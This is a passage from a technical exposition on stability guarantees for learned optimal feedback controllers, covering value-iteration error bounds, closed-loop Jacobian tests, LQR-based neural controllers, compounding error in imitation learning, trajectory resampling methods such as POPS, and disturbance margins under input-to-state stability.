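The wider box has almost eight times the volume of the original. With thirty coefficients, the fit to the value function was worse over this larger region, and the theorem gave no guarantee, even for states near the target that the first controller's guarantee had covered. A larger training domain can give a larger guaranteed sublevel set, but only if the approximator is flexible enough to fit the value function throughout the domain. Even with 121 coefficients, the starting state is only just inside the guaranteed set, because its optimal cost is 4.12 and the limit is 4.16.

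All three controllers did well from this starting state, so an engineer could not have used the cost of that run to tell which of them had a guarantee, or for which states. Near-optimal cost from one start is much weaker evidence than a guarantee that covers every state in a set, because a run follows only a single curve through a four-dimensional box.

The second controller also performed well without meeting the condition, so failing the condition is not evidence of instability. Heydari concludes that the conditions are probably conservative. The derivation suggests why, since it uses the worst error ratio over all states and passes, assumes that the critic, actor and stopping errors all act in the harmful direction at once, and ignores the cost of the control effort.

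### Learning that continues during operation

In the spacecraft example, training ends before the controller flies. Some engineers want a controller to keep learning while it runs the system, for example because they lack an exact model. The early policies of value iteration are then hazardous. With V̂₀ = 0, the first policy minimizes only the immediate cost U(x, u), so it applies no input. In the one-state example, the state would then go to infinity from any nonzero initial state.

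Policy iteration is the usual alternative. It needs a stabilizing policy to start from, and it computes the full value function of the current policy before improving it. Granzotto, Lindamulage De Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Policy iteration*, give conditions under which every iteration produces a robustly stabilizing policy, provided the minimization at each iteration has a solution.

Heydari shows in *Stabilizing Value Iteration* that value iteration can have the same property if it also starts from the value function V₀ of a stabilizing policy. The first pass chooses the best input at each state instead of the old policy's input, so V₁ ≤ V₀ everywhere. By induction, the functions never increase from one pass to the next. The policy from pass i therefore satisfies

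Vᵢ(f(x, hᵢ(x))) = Vᵢ₊₁(x) − U(x, hᵢ(x)) ≤ Vᵢ(x) − U(x, hᵢ(x))

and Vᵢ is a Lyapunov function for it.

Approximation errors can make the functions increase again. Heydari (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Optimal Adaptive Control using Value Iteration with Approximation Errors*, bounds the increase and derives a limit on c. The limit depends on a number γ for which V₀(x) ≤ γU(x, 0) throughout the domain, so γ compares the total future cost under the initial policy with the cost of a single step. Each policy is stabilizing when applied on its own if

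c < 1 + 2γ − √(4γ² + 4γ)

and the condition for a policy that changes during operation is

c < 1 + 4γ − √(16γ² + 8γ)

For large γ, these limits are close to 1/(4γ) and 1/(8γ).

Heydari tested the first condition on the Van der Pol oscillator, using a polynomial critic of degree up to four on the domain where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. On a grid of 1,681 test states, c was 0.0021 and γ was about 24, which gives a limit of 0.010 on c. The policy from the sixth pass had a guaranteed level of 14.39, and the simulated trajectories stayed in the corresponding set and converged. The measured c is also below the limit for a changing policy, which works out to about 0.005.

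These limits are far stricter than the condition c < 1 for finished training. At the spacecraft's starting state, the optimal cost is about 20 times U(x, 0), so γ must be at least 20 for any initial policy, and c must be below about 0.012. The spacecraft critic has c = 0.15, more than ten times that limit. The limits are stricter during training because they must cover the worst change that accumulated errors could cause in any pass, whereas after training an engineer can measure how much V̂ changed in the last pass and use that as δ.

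The guaranteed set is also smaller while the policy is changing. For a level r at which the sublevel set of the optimal value function V lies inside the training domain, Heydari proves convergence from starting states where V̂₀(x) ≤ (1 − c)r. The factor 1 − c barely shrinks this set when c is 0.0021, but using V̂₀ can shrink it much more, because V̂₀ approximates the cost under the initial policy. If that cost is high, V̂₀ reaches the permitted level close to the target, and only a small set of starting states qualifies. Choosing r also requires a lower bound on V, because V itself is unknown.

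### Errors that remain at the target

Heydari's limit on the error requires the fit to be exact at the target. In *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration* (2019), Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues argue that this may be difficult to ensure. Their analysis allows nonzero error at the target, and also covers discounted costs and targets that are sets of states, such as a repeating cycle.

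The resulting form of stability is weaker. If an error of constant size e remains, the inequality above guarantees a decrease in V̂ only where (1 − c)U(x, 0) is greater than e. In the spacecraft problem with c = 0.15, an error of 0.001 would leave a ball of radius 0.034 around the target in which V̂ might rise. Postoyan and colleagues therefore prove local practical stability, meaning the state comes close to the target and more accurate fits can bring it closer.

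They also state their condition for the final function. If V̂ is the final fit, they limit how far

min over u of { U(x, u) + V̂(f(x, u)) }

exceeds V̂(x). In Heydari's theorem, c is the worst error ratio over all passes, although the step that proves the decrease uses only the last pass. A test of the final function can therefore accept a critic whose early fits were poor.

Early stopping has the same effect near the target as a constant fitting error. In *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026) study early stopping separately by assuming that every pass is exact. They establish practical stability under the common rule of stopping when two successive functions differ by less than a fixed constant. The state converges to the target itself under additional conditions, including a tolerance that shrinks as the state approaches the target. They leave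 approximation errors to future work, but their numerical results suggest that the findings remain relevant with such errors.

Liu shows how to check the stricter requirement near the target, where comparing the residual directly with the state cost becomes unreliable because both approach zero. Subtracting a constant and a linear term from V̂ makes the residual and its slope zero at the target. If Q(x) ≥ α‖x‖² near the target for some positive α, and the second derivatives of r have norm at most 2ρα on a ball around the target, then |r(x)| ≤ ρQ(x) throughout that ball.

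Liu applied this to an inverted pendulum with both state variables between −1 and 1, using a network of 400 hidden units. A verification program established the bound with ρ = 0.00022 for every state in that square. On sublevel sets inside the square, the controller's cost is therefore at most about 0.044 percent above the optimum. The check took 132 seconds on one graphics processor. The pendulum has only two state variables, however, and Liu describes verification in higher dimensions as still challenging.

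## Accurate controllers that fail to stabilize the system

Liu's check of the inverted pendulum covered every state in a square, which is practical with two state variables. For larger systems, engineers typically judge a fitted controller by its average error on optimal states and inputs kept out of training. A controller can do well on that test and still make the system unstable, even without a gust or other disturbance.

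### How a small error can destabilize the loop

The one-state system dx/dt = x³ + u shows how this can happen. Its optimal closed loop is dx/dt = −x√(1 + x⁴). Suppose a fit adds a small ripple to the optimal controller:

û = u* + 0.02 sin(100x)

The error never exceeds 0.02, about half of controller B's largest error on the training domain, but the ripple is steep. Near zero it adds about +2x to the input, while the optimal feedback contributes −x, so the closed loop there is dx/dt ≈ x. This makes the target unstable, and the state moves away from it until it settles near 0.019 or −0.019. Stability at an equilibrium depends on the controller's slope there, which a bound on the error does not limit.

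A fitted controller can also move the equilibrium. If its error is a constant 0.02, the input at the target is no longer zero, and the state settles near x = 0.02. Heydari's condition on the actor rules out both faults because it requires the error to shrink to zero at the target, which ordinary training does not require.

In both examples the state stays within about 0.02 of the target because the controller's error is small everywhere. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang prove a general version of this result in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* by treating the error as a disturbance. If the worst error on a ball around the target is small enough, trajectories that start close to the target end up within a distance of it proportional to that error.

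A controller with a small average error can still fail to stabilize the system if its error is large in a small region. For example, the error could be zero except between x = 0.49 and x = 0.51, where it rises linearly to 0.6 at the midpoint and then falls linearly to zero. The average error over the training domain is then 0.003, the same as for controller B, which returns every state in the domain to zero. But at x = 0.5, the error pushes the state outward at a rate of 0.6, which exceeds the inward rate of 0.515, so the state cannot return to zero. Every trajectory that starts above about 0.4986 ends at a new equilibrium near 0.5014.

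Reporting the largest test error instead of the average helps only if a test state lands in the right place. The outward push exceeds the inward rate on an interval 0.0028 wide, or 0.14 percent of the domain, so 500 random test states all miss it about half the time. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues give the general formula. Let δ be the true largest error and δ_N the largest found at N independent random states. Then

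Pr(δ > δ_N + ε) = Fᴺ

where F is the probability that a single random state has an error more than ε below δ. This goes to zero as N grows, but F gets closer to 1 as the number of states rises. A faulty region that spans a tenth of the range of every coordinate fills 10 percent of a one-state domain and only a fraction 10⁻⁶⁴ of a 64-state one. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the worst error with an optimization method, although each evaluation requires solving a separate optimal control problem.

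### The closed-loop Jacobian test

An engineer can check the slope directly. The first step is to solve f(x, û(x)) = 0 numerically for an equilibrium x̄ near the target, since the fit may have moved it. Close to x̄, the deviation x − x̄ obeys a linear equation whose matrix is the closed-loop Jacobian:

A_cl = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂û/∂x)

with all derivatives taken at x̄. If every eigenvalue of A_cl has a negative real part, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, almost every nearby trajectory moves away. A largest real part of exactly zero leaves the question open. For the ripple, ∂f/∂x = 3x² is zero at the target, ∂f/∂u is 1 and the controller's slope is −1 + 2, so A_cl = 1 and the target is unstable.

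In *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018) write out this matrix entry by entry for neural controllers, showing explicitly how it depends on the network's gradient. Training usually fits the network's outputs and affects its gradient only indirectly. They point out that training also involves random steps, so repeating it can give different weights and a closed loop with different properties.

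Izzo and colleagues also describe a cause of error at the target. In their problems, the system must reach the target in finite time, and the optimal input on arrival depends on the route. Every optimal trajectory ends at the target, so the data contain many conflicting inputs for that state, and the network tends to learn roughly their average. To avoid this, they replace these inputs with the one that holds the system at rest. They also use smooth activation functions so that the network's derivatives exist everywhere.

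The Jacobian test applies only close to one equilibrium. The controller with the bump at 0.5 passes it because its slope at zero is exactly optimal.

### Failures in a 64-state system

Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues applied the test to an unstable version of Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. They represented the flow by its values at 64 points, which gave a system with 64 states and two control inputs. The dynamics were known, so they could compute optimal trajectories and fit networks to them.

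The 2021 experiments used training sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 trajectories. For each size, ten networks of every type were trained, each with new random trajectories and new initial weights. The test set had 66,060 states from 400 further trajectories. After the eigenvalues of A_cl were computed, each closed loop was simulated from 100 random starting states at distance 1.2 from the target. This is about the largest distance in the training data, so the runs began at the edge of the training domain. Each controller was judged by its worst run, because a controller that fails from even one start is unreliable.

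The simulations included no disturbance. In one run, an ordinary network followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then became unstable. An unstable equilibrium near the target would explain this delay, because the feedback would first bring the state close and the small remaining deviation would then grow.

Ordinary networks were not even locally stable until they reached high test accuracy, which took a large training set. More accurate networks were stable more often, but some very accurate ones still failed. The group calls the failing share "surprisingly large" and plots the result for every network instead of stating a failure rate. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* repeats the experiment with more network types and 500 test trajectories. Only the most accurate of the ordinary networks in that paper stabilized the system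 from all 100 starting points.

Test accuracy was a better guide to cost than to stability. Among the networks that stabilized the system, the more accurate ones had lower costs and usually outperformed LQR. An engineer can therefore use test error to compare controllers already known to be stable, but needs other evidence to establish stability.

### Building the LQR gain into the network

The remedy that Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues propose starts from the LQR controller u = −Kx, where the matrix K is the gain. LQR stabilizes the linearized system, so it also stabilizes the real one near the target. Their first designs add a neural network N(x) to it. With the target at zero and the limits on the input left out, one of these is

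û(x) = −Kx + N(x) − N(0)

Subtracting N(0) makes the control input at the target exactly right, so the target stays an equilibrium. The controller's slope there is −K plus the network's slope, which need not be small. But LQR tolerates fairly large changes in its gain, and in the 2021 experiments every network of this type stabilized the system from all 100 starts, even with low test accuracy. So did every network in a variant that approximates the gradient of the value function. An older design adds a network to a value function built from the LQR solution and does not guarantee that the target is an equilibrium. Of its 50 networks, 48 succeeded.

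The 2022 designs also remove the network's slope at the target:

û(x) = −Kx + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x

where N′(0) is the network's Jacobian at zero. The controller's slope at the target is then exactly −K whatever the weights are, so the target is asymptotically stable even if training goes badly. A second version multiplies x by a matrix that a network computes, [N(x) − N(0)]x, which has zero slope at the target without any explicit subtraction. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove that both forms can still approximate any continuous controller on a compact set, provided it is smooth near the target. Training took less than eight minutes in the 64-state problem.

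The guarantee is local and does not specify how large the stable region is. In the one-state example, this correction would remove the ripple's slope at zero and make the target stable again. It would not remove the bump at 0.5, because the bump does not affect the controller near zero.

A controller can be stable at the target and still perform poorly over a larger domain, as one of the group's preliminary designs shows. This design multiplies a function of the LQR value by 1 + N(x), which scales the LQR gain at the target by κ = 1 + N(0). The target is stable whenever κ is above one half, and training always produced such a value. Yet over a large test domain, the design did no better than an ordinary network and much worse than the older LQR-based design. The local guarantee alone therefore does not explain why the other designs work well far from the target, a question the group leaves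 to future work.

### The aircraft

A harder test used a model of a small fixed-wing aircraft, without wind, that has 13 states: three for position, three for velocity, four for orientation and three for rotation rates. The controller uses the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder to bring the aircraft to a chosen altitude and course. The aircraft starts up to 150 meters above or below that altitude, with any roll or heading and up to 90 degrees of pitch. The group trained ten networks of each type on each of four data sets, ranging from 32 to 256 trajectories, and again ran 100 simulations per network.

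Most of the ordinary networks failed to stabilize the target, including well-trained ones. Their closed loops often had an equilibrium far from the target. If that equilibrium was stable, the aircraft would fly steadily at the wrong altitude, course or attitude. With one network, the aircraft stayed close to the optimal trajectory, then suddenly lost stability and settled into a steady state away from the target.

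LQR alone also failed from some initial states. The LQR-based networks sometimes failed too, which their purely local guarantee does not rule out, but they did clearly better than the ordinary networks and recovered from some states where LQR could not. From the initial state of the failed run just described, a network with the built-in gain had a cost 0.95 percent above the optimum, compared with 36.44 percent for LQR.

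*Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* reports that the ordinary networks had slightly higher test accuracy in this problem, but that the LQR-based networks were as good or better in both stability and cost. An engineer choosing between them by test error would have picked the less reliable type.

### Imitating a stable expert

Computing K requires a model of the dynamics, which an imitation learner may not have. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie study a learner that has only n recordings of an expert's states and inputs, each H steps long. It does not know the dynamics f and cannot consult the expert or try out its own policy. Its training error measures how much its inputs differ from the expert's at states the expert visited. Its execution error is the extra cost when the learned policy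 runs the system by itself.

They assume a very strong form of stability. For any two runs of the system, with starting states x₁ and x′₁ and inputs uₖ and u′ₖ,

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where ρ is below 1 and the sum runs over the steps up to t. The effect of any difference thus fades exponentially. This holds for the system without feedback and for the closed loop with the expert. If it also held for the closed loop with the learned policy, the execution error would be at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the training error, where L bounds the policy's slope. That factor does not depend on H. Exponential growth can therefore occur only if the learned policy destabilizes a system that would be stable with no feedback at all.

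Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some families of problems make this unavoidable for what they call simple policies. A simple policy has no memory, its average input is a smooth function of the state, and any randomness in it is the same at every state. In these families, a learner can bring the training error down to the order of εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. For any learning algorithm that returns simple policies, however, some problem in the family gives an execution error of at least a constant times

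min{ 1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²) }

where L and M bound the slope and curvature of the policy. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem covers every algorithm that uses only the demonstrations, including behavior cloning and offline reinforcement learning.

Earlier theory had found that error grows much more slowly, at most polynomially in H, for discrete choices such as words in a text, where a learner can match the expert's choice exactly most of the time. An exact match almost never happens with continuous inputs. A learner may fit a smooth function of one variable to within 1/n from n samples and still be slightly wrong at nearly every new point.

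### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems that the demonstrations cannot distinguish. For one choice of the paper's parameter, with state (y, z) and inputs u₁ and u₂, the next states are

System 1: y⁺ = 1.5y + 0.75z + u₁, z⁺ = −0.75y + u₂

System 2: y⁺ = −0.875y + 0.75z + u₁, z⁺ = u₂

Both systems return to the target with zero input, because their largest eigenvalues, 0.75 and 0.875, are below 1 in magnitude, as discrete-time stability requires. The expert for System 1 applies u₁ = −1.5y − 0.75z and u₂ = 0.75y. The expert for System 2 applies u₁ = 0.875y − 0.75z and u₂ = 0. Each expert brings its own system to zero in one step.

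Now suppose every demonstration near the target starts with y = 0. Both experts then apply u₁ = −0.75z and u₂ = 0, and both systems go to zero. The recordings are identical and contain no information about the right response when y is not zero.

A smooth policy is nearly linear close to the target, so if it matches the expert on these demonstrations, its first input must be u₁ = ay − 0.75z for some number a. In closed loop, each step multiplies y by 1.5 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.875 in System 2. System 1 is stable only if a lies between −2.5 and −0.5, and System 2 only if a lies between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges do not overlap, so no value of a stabilizes both systems. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes the magnitude of y grow by 18.75 percent per step in both, or more than 5,000-fold in 50 steps.

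Both systems would remain stable with no input, but a controller that applied none would not imitate the expert, whose input at the demonstrated states is −0.75z. In System 1, y would grow by half at each step without its interaction with z. The input −0.75z cancels this interaction and so removes the system's natural stability.

A learner could copy a linear expert exactly and keep y at zero, so the full construction also includes a second region of starting states, away from the target, where the next y is g(x) − u₁ for an unknown nonlinear function g. The expert applies u₁ = g(x), which makes the next y exactly zero. The learner only approximates g, so its next y is small but nonzero. No demonstration covered such a state, and the error grows from there.

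The argument depends on the dynamics being unknown to the learner. If they were known, the learner could consider only policies that stabilize the system, and the errors would not compound, although finding such a policy might take a lot of computation. The result also concerns the worst case and does not show how often real tasks have this structure.

The result is stronger for systems that are unstable without feedback. Their execution error can grow as 2ᴴεₙ, up to a constant limit, for every kind of policy, including randomized policies and policies with memory. The proof requires a state dimension of at least about 8 ln(2H), which is 43 for a run of 100 steps.

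### Ways around the result

Wider demonstrations, in which y is sometimes small but nonzero, remove the ambiguity because they record how the system and the expert respond to it. Simchowitz and colleagues make this precise by requiring the expert's states at each step after the first to have a smoothly varying probability density over a convex region, with little probability near the region's edge. The execution error of ordinary behavior cloning with a smooth policy then grows only in proportion to H, if the training error is small enough and the expert stabilizes the system.

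A more complex policy can also help. A simple example is a one-state system xₜ₊₁ = ±ρxₜ + uₜ with ρ above 1, where the learner does not know the sign. Any fixed linear feedback makes the state grow for at least one of the two signs. But a policy that alternates between −ρx and +ρx reaches zero within two steps whichever sign is right, as does a policy with memory that infers the sign from the first step. A random policy that picks −ρx or +ρx with equal probability at each step also reaches zero eventually, but it can produce large errors first. With probability 2⁻ᵗ, it has not reached zero after t steps and the state has grown by a factor of (2ρ)ᵗ.

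Two methods popular in robotics break the assumptions in similar ways. In action chunking, the policy outputs several inputs at once and applies them without measuring the state in between. If the system is stable on its own, errors shrink during each chunk. A diffusion policy generates its input by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, so its randomness can depend on the state.

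Simchowitz and colleagues compared these methods in simulation on the system from their proof. Behavior cloning with an ordinary network had large compounding errors, and its policy performed worse when run on the system as training continued, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy did better, and adding chunks of four or eight inputs improved it further. Random inputs beat all the learned policies over long runs, because the system's own stability kept the effects of those inputs from accumulating. These experiments cover only one system, which was designed to be difficult, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe the evidence for complex policies as preliminary. The 2025 paper *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* studies two of these remedies, chunking and wider data.

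### Training on the states the controller reaches

When an engineer can compute the optimal input at any state, a more direct remedy is to add training data at the states the learned controller actually reaches. The best-known method for this is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The engineer runs the current controller, computes the optimal input at each state it reached, adds these examples to the data, and trains again. The theorems about compounding error do not apply here, because they assume that the learner cannot get more optimal inputs after the initial dataset is collected.

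In optimal control, finding the optimal action for a new state takes a lot of computation because it requires solving a new trajectory problem. Zhang, Long and colleagues designed a method for this setting in *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (POPS). They first train a controller on complete optimal trajectories. They then run it only up to an intermediate time t₁, before it has strayed far, and compute new optimal trajectories from the states it reached. They replace the old data after t₁ with these trajectories and train a new network on the updated data. They then run the new controller up to a later time t₂ and repeat the process until they reach the final time. DAgger instead runs the first controller over the whole period, so some of its new data may come from states that a better controller would never reach.

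A one-state problem shows how much this can matter in theory. The system is dx/dt = u over a period of length T, and the cost is x(T)² plus the average of u² over time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner knows the right slope and has to learn only an offset, and that each computed trajectory contains a random error with scale ε, mean m and variance σ². Every method may use NT trajectories. The expected excess cost is then

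Plain sampling: (T² + 1)(m² + σ²/(NT))ε²

DAgger: at least (T²m²/4 + Tσ²/(3N))ε²

POPS: at most 3(m² + σ²/N)ε²

For T = 30, N = 100, m = 0.1, σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the excess cost is 0.093 for plain sampling, at least 0.024 for DAgger, and at most 0.0006 for POPS. The optimal cost from x = 1 is 0.0011. The excess cost grows with the square of T for plain sampling and DAgger, but not for POPS.

They also tested the method on landing a simulated quadrotor with twelve states. The landing takes 16 time units, and the controller was retrained twice, first on new trajectories from time 10 and then on new trajectories from time 14. From one starting state, the cost fell from 3,296.2 to 119.9 and then to 6.7, compared with an optimum of 6.3. Over 200 test starts, the average ratio of the controller's cost to the optimal cost fell from 16.43 to 3.69 and then to 1.17. Averaging the outputs of five separately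 trained networks lowered this ratio to 1.03.

The table compares POPS with other ways of choosing training trajectories, all of which add new starting states at time zero.

| Source of the added trajectories | Trajectory problems solved | Mean cost ratio | Median cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the controller reached (POPS) | 1,500 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Starts where the predicted cost was most wrong | 2,500 | 1.45 | 1.24 |
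| Starts with large optimal inputs | 1,500 | 1.75 | 1.44 |
| Starts with a high cost under the current controller | 1,500 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Random starts | 1,500 | 2.15 | 1.89 |

POPS did best even though its final network trained on 500 trajectories' worth of data while the others trained on 1,500, so the location of the data evidently mattered more than the amount.

POPS's advantage over DAgger was much smaller than in the one-state theory. With 500 trajectories per round, the mean cost ratios were 1.17 for POPS and 1.19 for DAgger, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. With 300 trajectories, they were 1.34 and 1.50. Most of the benefit in this problem therefore came from sampling the states the controller itself reaches, which both methods do.

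These runs had no disturbances, so the data may still lack states that only a gust would produce.

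## How large a disturbance the stable region can absorb

A controller that stabilizes the undisturbed system can also absorb some disturbance, because each step toward the target offsets part of any push away from it. The amount depends on how fast the loop converges, how close the state is to the edge of the stable region, and how large the learning error is.

### Input-to-state stability

A closed loop with its target at x = 0 is input-to-state stable if, for every starting state x₀ and every bounded sequence of disturbances,

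‖xₖ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(max ‖wⱼ‖)

where the maximum covers all steps j before k. The function β grows with the starting distance and falls to zero as k increases. The function γ is zero at zero and grows with the disturbance. The effect of the starting state therefore fades, and the distance that remains is at most γ of the largest disturbance. With no disturbance, the formula reduces to asymptotic stability.

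For example, the linear system xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + wₖ satisfies |xₖ| ≤ 0.9ᵏ|x₀| + 10 max|wⱼ|, and a constant disturbance of 0.1 can hold the state at a distance of 1 from the origin.

Engineers usually prove the property with a Lyapunov function. As Schoellig and colleagues state the theorem, it is enough to find a V with

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) ≤ −α(‖xₖ‖) + σ(‖wₖ‖)

at every state, where α and σ are zero at zero and increasing, and α grows without limit. Far from the target, α exceeds σ and V falls. Close to it, the disturbance may raise V.

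### Stability on a bounded set

Learned controllers rarely meet the definition because it covers every starting state and every bounded disturbance, however large. The proof requires V to decrease at arbitrarily distant states, but a fitted controller's error bound holds only on its training domain. Input limits can also make the definition impossible to meet. If dx/dt = u + w and the motor is limited to |u| ≤ 1, no controller can keep x bounded under a constant disturbance w = 1.1.

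In the one-state example, the optimal controller satisfies |x(t)| ≤ e⁻ᵗ|x₀| + max|w| for every initial state and every disturbance. Controller B satisfies the same bound if |x₀| and |w| are both at most √2, but it diverges under a constant disturbance of 1.9.

Deng and Wang (2026), in *Regional Input-to-State Stability for Systems on Riemannian Manifolds*, define this weaker property using a domain D on which the model is valid or the system may operate. The loop is regionally input-to-state stable on a set D₁ inside D if, for some limit δ, every trajectory that starts in D₁ under a disturbance that stays below δ remains in D and satisfies the formula above.

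Allowing a larger set of starting states generally reduces the disturbance a controller can withstand. Controller B, for example, returns a state of 1.5 to zero if nothing disturbs it, but a constant push of just 0.5 from that state makes it diverge.

Even a system that always converges can leave D before it does. Deng and Wang study dx/dt = −(¼ + ½cos t)x + w with D the interval from −1 to 1. This equation is input-to-state stable on the whole line, but the coefficient of x is positive during part of each cycle, and the state can grow by about 41 percent before it shrinks again. A state that is at 0.75 when this growth begins therefore leaves D even without a disturbance. Deng and Wang's Lyapunov function guarantees that the state stays in D if it starts within 1/e ≈ 0.37 of zero and the disturbance stays below 1/(8e) ≈ 0.046.

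Proving that some stable region exists is often easy. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) gives conditions for a related property, incremental input-to-state stability, which compares two trajectories with each other rather than one trajectory with the target. Under very mild assumptions, a designer can always satisfy these conditions in a small enough region. The useful information is therefore the size of the region and the disturbance limit.

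### Deriving the disturbance bound

Let V be a Lyapunov function for the undisturbed closed loop, such as a fitted value function, and let S be the set where V(x) ≤ r, with all of S inside the training domain. Suppose that at every x in S one undisturbed step lowers V by at least a(x), and that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. The disturbed system moves to f(x, π(x)) + w. Without w, the new value of V would be at most V(x) − a(x), and w can raise it by at most L‖w‖. Therefore

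V(next) ≤ V(x) − a(x) + L‖w‖

Consider first a single kick that moves the state from x to x + w between two control steps. The controller has no time to lower V, so the new value is at most V(x) + L‖w‖, and the state stays in S if

‖w‖ ≤ (r − V(x))/L

After the kick, the undisturbed loop returns the state to the target. The allowance is largest at the target, where it is r/L, and falls to zero at the edge of S. If the kick acts during a control step, the decrease a(x) raises the allowance to (r − V(x) + a(x))/L.

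A persistent disturbance can push the state at every step, so the state is sure to remain in S only if

L‖w‖ ≤ r − V(x) + a(x)

at every x in S. Near the target the condition is easy to meet because V(x) is small. At the edge, only the decrease a(x) is available to offset the disturbance. An engineer must also check states slightly inside the edge, because in discrete time the state can jump over it.

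The condition is simpler if each undisturbed step reduces V to at most a fraction q of its value, with q below 1. Then V(next) ≤ qV(x) + L‖w‖, and S is robustly invariant if

‖w‖ ≤ (1 − q)r/L

Applying the inequality repeatedly, with w̄ as the largest disturbance, gives

V(xₖ) ≤ qᵏV(x₀) + Lw̄/(1 − q)

This is input-to-state stability in terms of V, with one term that fades and another proportional to the disturbance. If V falls by 1 percent per step, the largest persistent disturbance the region can absorb is one hundredth of the largest single kick it can absorb at the target. Slow convergence therefore reduces robustness to a steady wind far more than to a gust.

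Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, derive a bound of this form but take L only on the set S. The disturbed state may lie outside S, where V could be steeper, so using the inequality for every w requires an L that also holds in a margin around S as wide as the largest disturbance.

For disturbances within the bound, an L measured on S is enough if V is continuous and S lies strictly inside the domain. If the straight line from f(x, π(x)) to the disturbed state left S, V would equal r at the exit point, before the full distance ‖w‖ was covered. V would have risen by less than L‖w‖ by then, but the bound means that it must rise by at least L‖w‖ to reach r. The line therefore stays in S.

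None of these conditions can hold if the disturbance is unbounded. If w is Gaussian noise, it has some chance of exceeding the allowance at every step, and the state is certain to leave S eventually. If that chance is one in a million per step, the probability of staying in S for a million steps is about 37 percent. Schoellig and colleagues describe a stochastic version of the theory in which V must fall on average, up to a constant. A controller fitted on a bounded set does not automatically meet that condition, because the condition must also hold outside the set.

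### The margin in the spacecraft example

The allowance for disturbances can be very small near the edge of the stable region, as it is for Heydari's spacecraft controller. After training on the wider box, the guaranteed set includes states with values up to 4.16. The starting state has a value of about 4.10, which leaves a margin of about 0.06.

Converting this margin into a distance requires the slope of V. Treating V as quadratic, so that it grows with the square of the distance from the target, gives a rough estimate. Raising V by 1.5 percent, from 4.10 to 4.16, then requires moving about 0.7 percent farther from the target. The starting state is 0.453 from the target, so a kick of roughly 0.003 directly away from it uses up the margin. A smaller kick could be enough in a direction where V rises more steeply. From rest at the target, a kick would have to be about 0.46 in the same direction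 as the first to reach the edge.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in V. The value 4.10 comes from the critic that Heydari trained on the narrower box. Using the optimal cost of 4.12 instead reduces the estimated kick to about 0.002.

At this state the state cost is 0.205 per step, and Heydari's error ratio for this controller is 0.26. If the actor's error and the effect of early stopping are small, V should therefore fall by at least about 0.15 in the controller's first step, which more than triples the margin. The same numbers give a rough limit for a persistent disturbance. Near the edge in this direction, V has a slope of at least 18, so the minimum decrease of 0.15 offsets a push of no more than about 0.008 per step.

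A larger kick would void the guarantee without necessarily making the spacecraft unstable, since Heydari's conditions are probably conservative.

### Learning error as a disturbance

The same inequality can account for the error of the learned controller. Let π be a controller with a known Lyapunov function, such as an expert or an exact optimum, and let π̂ be the learned copy. Then

f(x, π̂(x)) = f(x, π(x)) + w(x), where w(x) = f(x, π̂(x)) − f(x, π(x))

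The copy therefore behaves like the original under a disturbance w(x) that depends on the state x. If the next state changes by at most ℓ per unit of input, then w(x) is at most ℓ times the copy's error at x. This disturbance is persistent and leaves less of the allowance for wind.

Fabiani and Goulart apply this idea to model predictive control, which optimizes a short sequence of future inputs at every step and applies only the first. They train networks to imitate such controllers on systems of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight states. They compute each network's largest error exactly, by optimization, and compare it with the tolerance from the disturbance bound.

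All six networks met the tolerance. Their largest errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283, and the tolerances from 0.47 to 1.78. But the test was not demanding, because in two cases the tolerance was above 1.5 and the predictive controller never applies an input larger than 1. A network that always returned zero would have passed in those cases, which is reasonable because the dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. The tolerances also depend on values of r and L that Fabiani and Goulart estimated numerically.

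The bound guarantees only that the state reaches a neighborhood of the target. To guarantee convergence to the target itself, Fabiani and Goulart also limit the slope of the error near the target. Four of the networks met this second limit. The other two still performed almost exactly like the original controller over 1,000 starting states, so the limit is conservative.

Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, show how learning error and an external disturbance share one allowance. Their disturbance affects the measurement, so the controller reads x + δ instead of x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ζ. The learned policy differs from the expert by at most ε on a ball of radius r around the target, and its slope is at most α. A wrong measurement can therefore change the input by at most αζ. Their condition is

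αζ + ε ≤ (1 − λ)r/ℓ

where λ, which is below 1, depends on how fast the expert's loop converges. It has the same structure as the bound for a persistent disturbance, with distance in place of V.

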